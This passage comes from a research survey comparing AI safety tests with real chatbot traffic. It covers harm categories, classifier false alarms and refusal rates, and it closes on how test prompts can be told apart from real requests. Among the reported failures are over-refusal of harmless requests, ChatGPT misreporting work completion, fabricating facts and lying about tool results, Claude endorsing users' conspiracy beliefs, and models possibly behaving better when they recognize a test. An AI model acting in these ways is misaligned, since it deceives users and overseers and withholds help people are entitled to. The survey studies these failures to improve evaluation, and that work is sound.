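| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 20.0% |

The rule could explain most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku and all of it for Mixtral, but far less than all of it for GPT-4o or the two small models above it. For 15 of the 16 models, the score with the document is below *q*².

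Another weakness of the comparison is that the instruction-alone scores are probably somewhat too high. In 361 of the cases, the task was to summarize or rewrite something. Without the document, a model has nothing to work on, so its reply is likely to be harmless whatever its safety training.

Even so, models' results with the instruction alone poorly predicted their results with the document added. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, ranked second of the eight open models with the instruction alone and seventh with the document. Lu and colleagues also found more unsafe replies when the document was relevant to the instruction and when the input was longer.

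These results don't show how often this happens in real traffic. The models date from 2024, and the team kept whichever instruction seemed most likely to cause trouble. Pasting in a tenancy agreement is much less risky. Developers should still worry that a model can refuse a request sent alone and then comply when the same request comes with several pages of text.

Very long inputs can also make models refuse more often. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded agents' inputs with extra text and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably, with large increases for some models. Task performance had already dropped sharply at about 100,000 tokens, even for models built to accept more than a million. An agent that refuses more at that length may simply have lost track of the task. The refusal rate also doesn't distinguish an agent that declines at once from one that stops after it has begun.

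### Wording, typing errors and missing details

Small changes of wording can matter even in short prompts. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) rewrote its unsafe requests in 20 ways and compared how often models complied. When the requests were phrased as questions, six of eight models complied less often, by 2–13%. When they used technical terms, all eight complied more often, by 8–19%. Nurses and chemists routinely use technical terms, so a test in plain English may understate how readily a model answers them. These results are for unsafe requests and don't show that models give professionals worse answers to legitimate ones.

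The effect of ordinary typing errors on safety is much less clear, because most experiments with garbled text test deliberate attacks, which are poor evidence about someone typing fast on a phone. An error could plausibly cause harm by hiding a word that would have triggered a more cautious response, or by changing the name of a drug. It could just as well make no difference, since current models are good at interpreting text with errors.

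A researcher could easily test the effect of typing errors by correcting the spelling in real messages and sending a model both versions. Only the pairs with different outcomes would be informative. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, only the misspelled version got a harmful reply 15 times and only the corrected version did 5 times. If errors made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so this would be moderate evidence that errors matter. The researcher would also need several replies to each version.

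The effect of missing details is better documented. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) sorted 16,447 requests for advice from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat by how people asked. One style, which made up roughly one in six requests in the largest collection, was long but contained little useful information. Models gave these users shorter and vaguer answers and didn't ask what they meant. Another style contained just as little useful information, yet models did ask those users for clarification. The difference held within every group of topics and for messages of similar length.

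This may be because a long message looks complete, but the study can't establish that, since people who write in different styles may also want different things. The study also didn't grade harm. But a rambling account of a medical problem that leaves out the patient's age would be typical of this style, and a vague answer could be worse than asking for it.

### Simulated users are too easy

To test long conversations, developers often have a language model play the user. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) checked how realistic this is in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. They took about 1,000 English conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a user spent at least four turns on one task, and had simulated users attempt the same tasks with a chatbot. Most of the simulators were ordinary models told to act like a person, while UserLM was trained on real WildChat messages.

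| Who wrote the user's side | Words per conversation | Error rate from a grammar checker |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 9.17 |
| UserLM | 90 | 10.77 |
| Gemma 3 | 309–412 | about 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 418–524 | 2.06–2.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659–2,102 | 6.52–9.91 |

Real users wrote about 21 words per turn. The ordinary models wrote at least twice as much per conversation, volunteered more about their supposed lives and praised the chatbot more. GPT-5.2 came close to the human error rate under one set of instructions but still wrote more than four times as many words. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may be too optimistic, which seems right for ordinary tasks. Their sample left out WildChat's toxic conversations, so it doesn't show how well models imitate users who want something harmful.

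Training on real messages helped, although UserLM wrote too little and often misjudged when to end a conversation. For now, replaying real conversations is safer for developers who have them, but the user's later messages were written in response to a different model and may not fit the new model's replies.

### Why tests stay short and clean

One practical reason for test makers to avoid messy prompts is that clean ones make it easier to compare two models' scores. If a model fails on a misspelled request in the middle of a long document, it may have misread the request, lost track of it in the surrounding text, or judged it acceptable. The last explanation is much more likely when the request is a clean sentence.

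Short prompts also take less computation to test. At 19 tokens each, 520 prompts come to about 10,000 tokens. LongSafety's cases contain about 8.4 million words, and each model has to process them twice.

Grading also gets harder, because a reply that lists the methods of a cyberattack may be a fair summary of an article on defending against it, and a grader given only the reply could mark it unsafe. Lu and colleagues used three model roles: one to analyse the risk in the instruction, one to summarize the document and one to decide. The combination was right 92% of the time on their own test set. That is accurate enough to detect a drop of 30 points, but not to measure a harm rate well below 1%.

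Clean prompts may help a model recognize a test, and they leave developers without separate harm rates for long inputs, late turns and careless messages. The effect of leaving out long inputs depends on how common they are in real use. If long inputs were three times as likely as short ones to get a harmful reply, a test with only short prompts would slightly underestimate the harm rate on a chat site where 5% of inputs are long, but would underestimate it by almost two-thirds in API traffic where 90% are long.

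## Which harms appear in real traffic and which are tested

Sexual content is by far the most common harm that classifiers find in public chat logs. The best-known public test sets have few prompts about it and many about hacking, fraud, misinformation and weapons. Part of this difference is real, but part arises because the classifier used to produce the chat log figures had no category for fraud, hacking or weapons.

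### What the classifier found

Zheng and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on every message in LMSYS-Chat-1M and counted a conversation as flagged if the classifier marked any message in it, by the user or the model. It flagged 54,427 conversations, or about 5%. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's classifier on WildChat but counted individual turns, and it flagged 6.05% of user turns.

| Category | LMSYS-Chat-1M: flagged conversations | Share of flagged conversations | WildChat: share of all user turns | Share of flagged user turns |
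|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62% | 5.93% | 98% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 39% | 0.70% | 12% |
| Violence | 9,499 | 17% | 0.79% | 13% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 7% | 0.14% | 2% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 2% | 0.05% | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a conversation or turn can fall into several categories. The 98% for WildChat comes from an appendix table (5.93 of 6.05 points), but the main text gives 88.51%, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference. Sexual content, often in role-play, is by far the largest category on either figure.

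Sexual content is also the most common category under a second classifier, but by a smaller margin. Zhao and colleagues also ran Detoxify, an open classifier, which flagged 8.12% of user turns and labelled 4.81% of turns sexually explicit, or about 59% of those it flagged. Only 3.73% of turns were flagged by both classifiers. When the researchers read examples that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic, so each classifier misses many toxic turns.

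The larger problem is that the classifiers weren't built to detect fraud. A polite request for a phishing email or a way into someone's bank account fits none of their categories, which are sexual content, hate, harassment, violence and self-harm. The table therefore can't show whether sexual requests outnumber requests for help with fraud.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, offers a rough check. It sorts harmful prompts into the 14 categories of Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier, which include weapons and non-violent crime. Its sample includes 60 prompts chosen to preserve the natural pattern of harmful requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M, with a cap on each category. By my count from its table, 36 of the 60 were about sexual content, sex crimes or child sexual exploitation, and 14 were hateful. None were about weapons of mass destruction, non-violent crimes or elections.

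This is weak evidence that the log contains far more sexual and hateful requests than requests for help with fraud or weapons. A category that made up 2% of harmful prompts would be missing from about 30% of random samples of 60, and any filter for harmful prompts catches more of the kinds it detects best.

A "harassment" label also does not always mean that the user insulted the assistant. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from the same log (*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*). They took 223 user turns that the classifier had flagged for harassment or hate but that contained none of the hostile phrases on their list. A language model judged that only 8.1% of these were aimed at the assistant. Most of the others asked the assistant to write something toxic, such as a racist joke. A test of how a model responds to insults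 would miss nearly all of these turns.

### The mix depends on the model

Vicuna-33B and Vicuna-13B are two sizes of the same open model, and the same website offered both. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 22.8% of Vicuna-33B's conversations contained a flagged user message (7,083 of 31,111), against 3.2% of Vicuna-13B's (15,925 of 490,712). Vicuna-33B accounted for 3% of all conversations but at least 13% of the flagged ones.

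The kinds of harm also differed by model. Of the conversations in which the classifier flagged a reply, 93% involved sexual content for Vicuna-33B, 81% for Vicuna-13B and 34% for Llama-2-13B-chat. The Llama figure is based on only 53 conversations.

Zeng and colleagues examined whether models provoke such messages or attract the people who send them. They compared users' first messages, which come before the model has said anything, with later ones. Across 24 models, the share of messages flagged for harassment or hate ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% for first messages, but only from 0.34% to 2.26% for later ones. Removing repeated opening prompts narrowed the first range but still left a fifteenfold difference between the highest and lowest models, so most of the variation seems to come from who uses each model and what they use it for.

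The log doesn't record whether a visitor chose a model or was assigned one at random. Some people may have picked a model they expected to be permissive, while others may have adapted their prompts to the model they were using. Size and family don't predict well how much harassment a model received, since Vicuna-7B was among the models that received the least.

This complicates the formula for the overall harm rate, R. If a developer makes a model more permissive, the harm rate on forbidden requests may rise, and so may the share of traffic they make up, because people who want forbidden content will hear that the model provides it. A forecast of R that uses traffic shares from an older model would then be too low.

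### What ChatGPT gets wrong

The public logs mostly record what people ask for, while Williams and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT gave a reply it shouldn't have. GPT-5 models used written criteria to grade replies by GPT-5.4 Thinking from two weeks in March 2026. The table gives violations per 100,000 turns.

| Forbidden content | Rate | Misleading conduct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | Fabricated facts | 322.3 |
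| Harassment | 63.4 | Misrepresenting work completion | 259.1 |
| Hate | 39.0 | Concealing uncertainty | 246.8 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | Lying about tools | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | Calculator hacking | 35.2 |
| Violence | 13.7 | Claiming real-world experiences | 34.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | Needless requests for confirmation | 17.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | Claiming to work in the background | 8.3 |
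| Mental health | 5.2 | | |
| Extremism | 4.6 | | |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | | |

These figures count replies, not requests. Sexual content is still the largest category, as in the public logs, but it makes up only about a third of the forbidden content.

Fabricated facts alone were more common than all eleven kinds of forbidden content combined, which total 311.5 if no reply was counted twice and less otherwise. The fabricated facts category covers only cases where the model presented something as true although its written reasoning indicated that it wasn't, so it excludes honest mistakes. Lying about tools means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. Calculator hacking means the model used a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The rates don't separate an invented detail in a pub quiz, which may be harmless, from one in medical advice, which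 may be dangerous.

A developer could halve its model's rate of unsafe responses to a set of harmful requests without addressing these failures, which are the most common in the table.

The rates for rare categories are less certain because they are based on few cases. At 3.7 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 26 self-harm violations. The study also left out API and business traffic, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep in a user's history. People may well prefer Temporary Chats for sexual or very personal subjects.

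The order of the categories changed within a few months. With GPT-5, the first model in the series, violent wrongdoing had the second-highest rate, at 35.2 per 100,000, and hate was at 11.4. By GPT-5.4, the rate for violent wrongdoing had more than halved and the rate for hate had more than tripled. Rates also varied considerably from week to week under the same model, so differences between models don't explain all of the change.

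The two wrongdoing categories are the closest match to the requests for help with crime that many test sets concentrate on, but they don't separate fraud from hacking or drugs. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on accounts they have banned for scams, hacking and covert propaganda. These reports are good evidence that such misuse happens, but they cover selected cases and don't include the rate of each kind of misuse per 100,000 requests.

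### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of three kinds of distress. The table's last column adds GPT-5.4's rates for the closest categories of harmful reply.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | Messages per 100,000, October 2025 | Harmful replies per 100,000 turns, March 2026 |
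|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 50 | 3.7 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 30 | 32.1 |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 10 | 5.2 |

For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society calculates that 0.15% of those users is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000.

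The last two columns cover different months and models and use different definitions, so dividing one by the other would be wrong. Harmful replies about suicide and self-harm were the rarest of the three types, even though suicidal messages were the most common. GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy reliance about as often as users had shown signs of it five months earlier, perhaps because it sometimes did so with users who showed no such signs.

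One possible reason is that OpenAI had been testing for suicide and self-harm for longer. When it published these figures, it announced that it was adding emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. In deliberately difficult test conversations, the previous version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 77% of cases involving suicide or self-harm, 50% involving emotional reliance and 27% involving other mental health problems. The updated version scored 91%, 97% and 92%.

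The previous model thus did worst on the two subjects missing from the standard tests. The three sets may not have been equally difficult, so this doesn't prove that the missing tests caused the weaker results, but one would expect such results if developers mainly fix the problems they test for.

OpenAI's additions also show that developers can learn from real use and expand their tests. Gaikwad accepts that this is useful but argues that it favours harms that reach developers through English-language news and reporting channels. Developers could take much longer to test for a similar pattern among users in a country with little English-language coverage.

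All these estimates are rough. OpenAI warns that small changes in how it detects such rare conversations can change the numbers considerably. Even clinicians who rated the model's replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

### Harm without a forbidden request

A conversation can damage a person's life even if nobody asks for anything forbidden. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what they call disempowerment, in which an assistant leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. They used Clio on 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations and those with malicious users, then a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

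A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The Decoder reports severe risks of distorted moral judgments in 1 in 2,100 conversations and of distorted actions in 1 in 6,000, with milder forms in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

In one group of conversations, Claude repeatedly agreed with users who believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. In another, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one. The requests in both groups would look like ordinary requests for advice.

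The ratings measure risk, and the researchers usually couldn't see what happened after a conversation. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had done something they regretted in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

The severe rates could also be too high. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly rated 5% of the milder cases as severe, those errors alone would produce a severe rate of about 1 in 1,200.

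The differences between topics are more trustworthy because they are large. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. A test that copied the topic mix of real traffic would take about 40% of its prompts from software development, where this harm is rarest. Users' ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, because people gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

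### What the test sets contain

*HarmBench* (2024) takes its categories from four AI companies' usage policies and from research on malicious use, not from records of what people ask. The counts below, except the one for copyright, come from *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), which used HarmBench to compare versions of a model.

| HarmBench category | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 25% |
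| Cybercrime | 67 | 17% |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 65 | 16% |
| Chemical and biological weapons, and drugs | 56 | 14% |
| Harassment and bullying | 25 | 6% |
| General harm | 22 | 6% |

Sexual content has no category of its own. It falls under "graphic and age-restricted content", one of three subjects in the general harm category, so it can account for at most 22 of the 400 prompts. Self-harm is split between harassment, which covers encouraging it, and illegal activities, which covers assisting suicide. Researchers often use even smaller samples. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) describes a random subset of 50 prompts, of which 13 are about copyright and 3 are about general harm.

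The mix of harms in a test affects the overall score. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, one version of Mistral Large complied with 35% of the 300 prompts that weren't about copyright. It complied with 72% of those about misinformation but 4% of those about harassment. If harassment had made up half of the prompts instead of a twelfth, the same behaviour would have given an overall compliance rate of about 21%.

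Other test sets have different gaps. *SORRY-Bench* sorted ten earlier sets into its own 44 categories and found too many prompts about hacking, fraud, social stereotypes and sexual content, and too few about self-harm and personal data. Test makers therefore don't always neglect sexual content. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) describes safety tests in general as repeating some categories and leaving gaps in others.

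Some developers still give every category the same number of prompts, as *SORRY-Bench* does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with 100 conversations for each harm category, about half of them adversarial. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of the harmful requests. That average weights every category equally, regardless of how often it comes up in real use.

Such an average can hide a weakness in one category. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash's unsafe rate on spoken requests was 28 points below its own average for physical harm and 17 points above it for psychological harm. Muse Spark 1.2 had a much lower average unsafe rate but was still unusually weak on psychological harm, which anyone choosing a model for a counselling app would need to know.

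### Does severity justify the difference?

Developers can reply that they test for help with weapons because of how bad it would be, not because users often ask for it. To take severity into account, one can add it to the formula for R:

**Expected harm = Σₖ (share of type k) × (harm rate on type k) × (severity of harm k)**

Suppose a user asks for help with a weapon capable of mass killing in one turn in a million, and the model gives useful help 5% of the time. That is 0.005 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, compared with 110.2 for forbidden sexual content from GPT-5.4. The weapons replies would have to be about 22,000 times as harmful on average to match the expected harm from the sexual content. They easily might be, if one of them could lead to thousands of deaths.

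This defence is also convincing because such failures are too rare to turn up in random samples of traffic, so developers have to look for them deliberately.

The severity of an answer about weapons depends on how much it helps someone make or use them. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a pilot test that counted replies as failures if they enabled or encouraged making weapons of mass destruction, but not if they only described it or stated facts about it. For child sexual exploitation, a description was enough to count as a failure. That distinction is reasonable, because a general account of how nerve agents work adds little to what an encyclopedia already says, while sexual material about children is harmful in itself. If a test fails every answer that mentions a dangerous chemical, those failures can't all be rated as severe as a real attack.

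Some test makers consider severity when choosing prompts. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) presents 1,100 medical prompts, 901 of them rated critical or high in severity. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) describes a set that deliberately combines potentially catastrophic requests with common misuse. Its successor, *BELLS-O* (2026), takes some categories from the systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and adds everyday ones such as plagiarism and spam.

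But severity doesn't explain the mix of prompts in HarmBench, which has nearly twice as many about copyright as about chemical weapons, biological weapons and illegal drugs combined. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI's standard tests left out psychosis and mania until late 2025. A chatbot that reinforces a delusion can contribute to a death, and OpenAI estimated that hundreds of thousands of users a week showed possible signs of these conditions. Both the severity and the frequency of those harms justified testing for them.

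Tests that reflect severity would also need many more prompts for the gravest harms. If a model gives no harmful replies to HarmBench's 56 prompts on weapons and drugs, its true failure rate on such prompts could still be about 5%, by the rule of three. That rate might be tolerable for requests for song lyrics, but it is far too high for requests about nerve agents.

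## False alarms on ordinary requests

Safety systems can also treat a harmless request as dangerous. A model may refuse it, or a separate classifier may block it or flag it for review. One false alarm usually does far less harm than helping with a serious crime. But nearly all real requests are harmless, so even a low error rate can affect many people.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose users send 1,000,000 turns, of which 0.2% are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful turns and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The table compares its results on this traffic with its results on a test set that is half harmful.

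| | Harmful | Harmless | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |
| Test set | 500 | 500 | 450 | 5 | 99% |

The classifier is equally good in both rows, and only the base rate of harmful requests differs. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of harmful turns the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless turns it wrongly flags, then

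**share of flags that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)**

Catching every harmful turn would raise the share of correct flags only to 17%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.18%, and a test with 500 harmless prompts can't confirm a rate that low. By the rule of three, even a test with no false alarms would be compatible with a rate of 0.6%. At that rate, about 23% of flags in real traffic would be correct.

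Developers can reduce false alarms by sending flagged turns to a second classifier. Suppose it catches 90% of the harmful turns it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves 1,620 correct flags and 499 false alarms, so 76% of flags are correct, but the second classifier misses another 180 harmful turns. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a message that one classifier gets wrong is more likely to be misclassified by another. Anthropic uses a version of this design in its newer jailbreak filters. A probe that reads Claude's internal activity screens all traffic using little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

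### Résumés and Dungeons & Dragons

Anthropic used Clio to look for such errors in its own safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each conversation in a random sample from Claude.ai for concern, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so concern scores account for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters.

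Clusters with many flags but low concern scores pointed to false alarms. These included:

- requests for help with résumés and job applications, perhaps because they contain personal details that also appear in attempts to track someone;
- programming questions related to security or networking;
- combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, which are full of weapons and damage.

In other clusters, the classifiers flagged too few conversations. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

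A cluster can include conversations that break no rules, so these percentages aren't exactly the share of violations caught. Tamkin and colleagues also treated the concern score as correct, so some apparent classifier errors may be Claude's. And a missed flag doesn't mean the user got harmful content, because the model may have refused. The comparison is more useful for finding which subjects confuse a classifier than for estimating its error rate. Those subjects can include ones that few people would think to put in a safety test, such as a paladin's armour class.

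### Classifiers trained on other people's words

Most early toxicity classifiers were trained on social media posts, where people usually state their views directly. Chatbot users are more likely to ask politely for something offensive. To see how much this difference matters, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TOXICCHAT*, collected 10,166 first messages that people had sent to a public demo of Vicuna in March and April 2023.

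Four of the researchers labelled the messages themselves. In a trial on 720 messages, they agreed 96% of the time. To save work, they then counted a message as harmless if Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, gave it a very low score. This would have missed only one of 48 toxic messages in the trial. Two people read each of the remaining messages and settled disagreements by discussion, and they used GPT-4 to help find toxic messages they had overlooked. They labelled 7.1% of the messages toxic, including jailbreak attempts.

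The researchers tested four existing classifiers, then trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on various datasets for comparison.

| Classifier | Share of flags that were right | Share of toxic messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 84.3% | 11.7% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on six older datasets | 50.2% | 37.2% |
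| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% |

HateBERT's flags were right slightly less often than flags on randomly chosen messages would have been. The other three existing classifiers instead missed most of the toxic messages. Training on real chatbot messages helped a great deal, especially with jailbreaks. The model trained this way caught 83.5% of them, while the one trained on older datasets caught 5.1%.

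Even the best model in the table would produce mostly false alarms on a service where fewer messages were toxic. Its results imply that it wrongly flagged at least 1.7% of harmless messages. If only 0.2% of messages were toxic and its error rates stayed the same, at most about 8% of its flags would be correct.

More recent work found a similar problem in detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in its ordinary test, but about 31% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections, 664 of them from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They had chosen the 872 prompts for their subject matter, such as security or instructions for AI models, without checking whether any detector flagged them.

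This rate wouldn't apply to general use, since most people don't ask about such things. But it suggests that programmers and security staff would get far more than their share of false alarms, as the Clio comparison also showed. Adjusting the detector's threshold couldn't solve the problem, because most of its mistakes had high confidence scores.

Shire and Kim also added harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts they had written themselves, but many remained on the prompts from public collections. A developer that tested the fix only on invented prompts would have thought it had worked.

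### A large drop on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open guardrail models, classifiers that screen messages for a chatbot. The test had 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

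Young wrote the new prompts for the study rather than taking them from real traffic, and often disguised a harmful aim as business or research. Of the 145 prompts, 135 were meant to be harmful, so the drop mostly measures missed attacks. Qwen3Guard's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and roughly a third of the harmful new ones. The public prompts may have been in its training data, or the new ones may be harder, and the study can't separate these explanations.

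Some of the misses may have been reasonable. One of the new prompts that Young presents as disguised attacks is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" An office worker who has just taken a training course could ask the same thing. A guardrail that blocked every question like this would do better on the new prompts but worse with real users.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but it got only 56.2% of the public prompts right to begin with. It also correctly allowed just 65.7% of the harmless prompts in the whole test, compared with 91.2% for Qwen3Guard. Even Qwen3Guard would raise mostly false alarms in real use if 0.2% of turns were harmful and it performed as it did in the full test. It would wrongly flag 8.8% of harmless turns and catch 82% of harmful ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. Its false-alarm rate on everyday messages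 is probably lower than in the test, because some of the harmless test prompts were written to resemble harmful ones.

### How often models refuse in real use

In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used a language model to identify refusals in English conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. In samples of general WildChat traffic from 2024 and 2025, GPT-4o refused in 4.2% of its replies, GPT-4o-mini in 5.7% and GPT-4.1-mini in 1.9%. The older models in LMSYS-Chat-1M refused in about 6–22% of their replies.

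These figures are upper limits on wrong refusals. They include correct refusals and replies saying that the model lacked some ability. WildChat's many sexual requests probably raise them too. The labels are also uncertain for replies that decline part of a request and help with the rest. In GPT-4o-mini's riskier conversations, a second classifier disagreed with 82% of the first one's refusal labels.

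Anthropic has measured how its jailbreak filters affect more typical users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the newer version had a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic in the first week after release. Even if all those refusals were wrong, that would be 500 per million, compared with 9,980 in the invented example. But these figures cover only the filters, and Claude can also refuse by itself.

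### How often they refuse in tests

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran XSTest and similar tests of excessive caution on six models in August 2026. A provider's filter can stop a request before the model finishes replying, so Jordan counted these blocks separately. Only Claude Opus 5 had many of them.

| Test | Harmless prompts | Opus 5: blocked by filter | Opus 5: refused by model | Five other models: refused by model |
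|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.4–2.8% |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.6–5.7% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 17.4% | 6.2% | 7.0–32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 13.0% | 15.7% | 15.2–45.2% |

XSTest is now too easy to reveal differences between these models. A rate of 0.4% is one prompt out of 250. FalseReject still shows large differences, but its refusal rates of up to 45% don't measure how often chatbots refuse harmless requests in ordinary use. Those rates depend heavily on how suspicious the test makers tried to make their prompts look.

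XSTest's rates happen to be close to the refusal rates in WildChat, but this doesn't show that XSTest predicts refusals in real use. XSTest counts only wrong refusals, on prompts that all look dangerous, while the WildChat rates include every refusal across a much wider mix of requests.

To forecast wrong refusals, a developer would also need to know how common suspicious-looking but harmless requests are. Suppose they make up 1% of traffic, and a model refuses 20% of them but only 0.01% of everything else. It would then wrongly refuse about 210 of every 100,000 requests, or 0.2%, and almost all of those would be suspicious-looking. The model would score badly on a hard test made up of such requests. Most users would never notice a problem, though a nurse who often asks about overdoses might notice it every day.

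Counting filter blocks separately helps show what needs fixing. On OR-Bench-Hard, the filter blocked nearly three-quarters of the harmless requests that Opus 5 didn't answer. Retraining the model to be less cautious wouldn't prevent those blocks.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how testers identify refusals. Across all the prompts in Jordan's screening, including harmful ones, a search for opening phrases such as "I'm sorry" gave refusal rates of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini and 7.0% for Opus 5. When two language models judged the full replies, the rates were 20.9% and 11.5%. GPT-5 mini often began with a refusal and then answered, while Opus 5 tended to decline more conversationally.

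### What users do after a refusal

In one set of WildChat conversations, GPT-4 Turbo received ten identical requests for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotizes her cousin into acting like a dog. It refused nine times and complied once.

Kireyev used this randomness to estimate how refusals affect users, comparing what people did after a refusal with what they did after an answer to a very similar prompt. The comparison included only conversations whose first message a moderation classifier had rated at least slightly risky. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and traffic sample with enough data, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

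When people stayed after a refusal, 58% of their non-empty messages repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% used jailbreak tactics or other pressure. Some of the original requests may have been harmless, so a developer's count of jailbreak attempts could include attempts by people it had wrongly turned away.

### Measuring wrong refusals

Wrong refusals should be easier to measure than missed harm, because they are all among the model's refusals. If a model refuses 2% of requests and graders find that 30% of a random sample of those refusals were wrong, the model wrongly refuses about 0.6% of all requests. A sample of 1,000 refusals would put the true figure between about 0.54% and 0.66%. Estimating missed harm with similar precision would mean searching through a huge number of ordinary replies.

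This method misses answers that are too cautious but aren't refusals. With GPT-5, OpenAI began training its model to give only the parts of an answer it considers safe when a request has both legitimate and harmful uses. This is often better for the user than a flat refusal, but a chemist who asks for a procedure and gets a general description of it may be no better off. Finding these cases requires graders who know what a useful answer would contain.

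## How easily tests can be told from real requests

Test prompts differ from real requests in topic, length and wording, among other ways. Together these differences may let a model recognize a test. If it then behaves more carefully, it will score better than its behaviour with users warrants. Researchers have measured the overall difference by comparing the two sets of prompts directly and by asking models to tell them apart.

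### Three ways to measure the difference

The simplest method uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that Clio also uses to group similar texts. One can picture each embedding as an arrow. The usual similarity score for two texts *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

**similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)**

Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Averaging the scores from pairing every test prompt with every real request gives a single measure of how similar the two collections are.

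That average takes no account of how varied each collection is. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does. Let x and x′ be random test prompts, y and y′ random real requests, k a similarity score and E an average over random draws. Then

**MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]**

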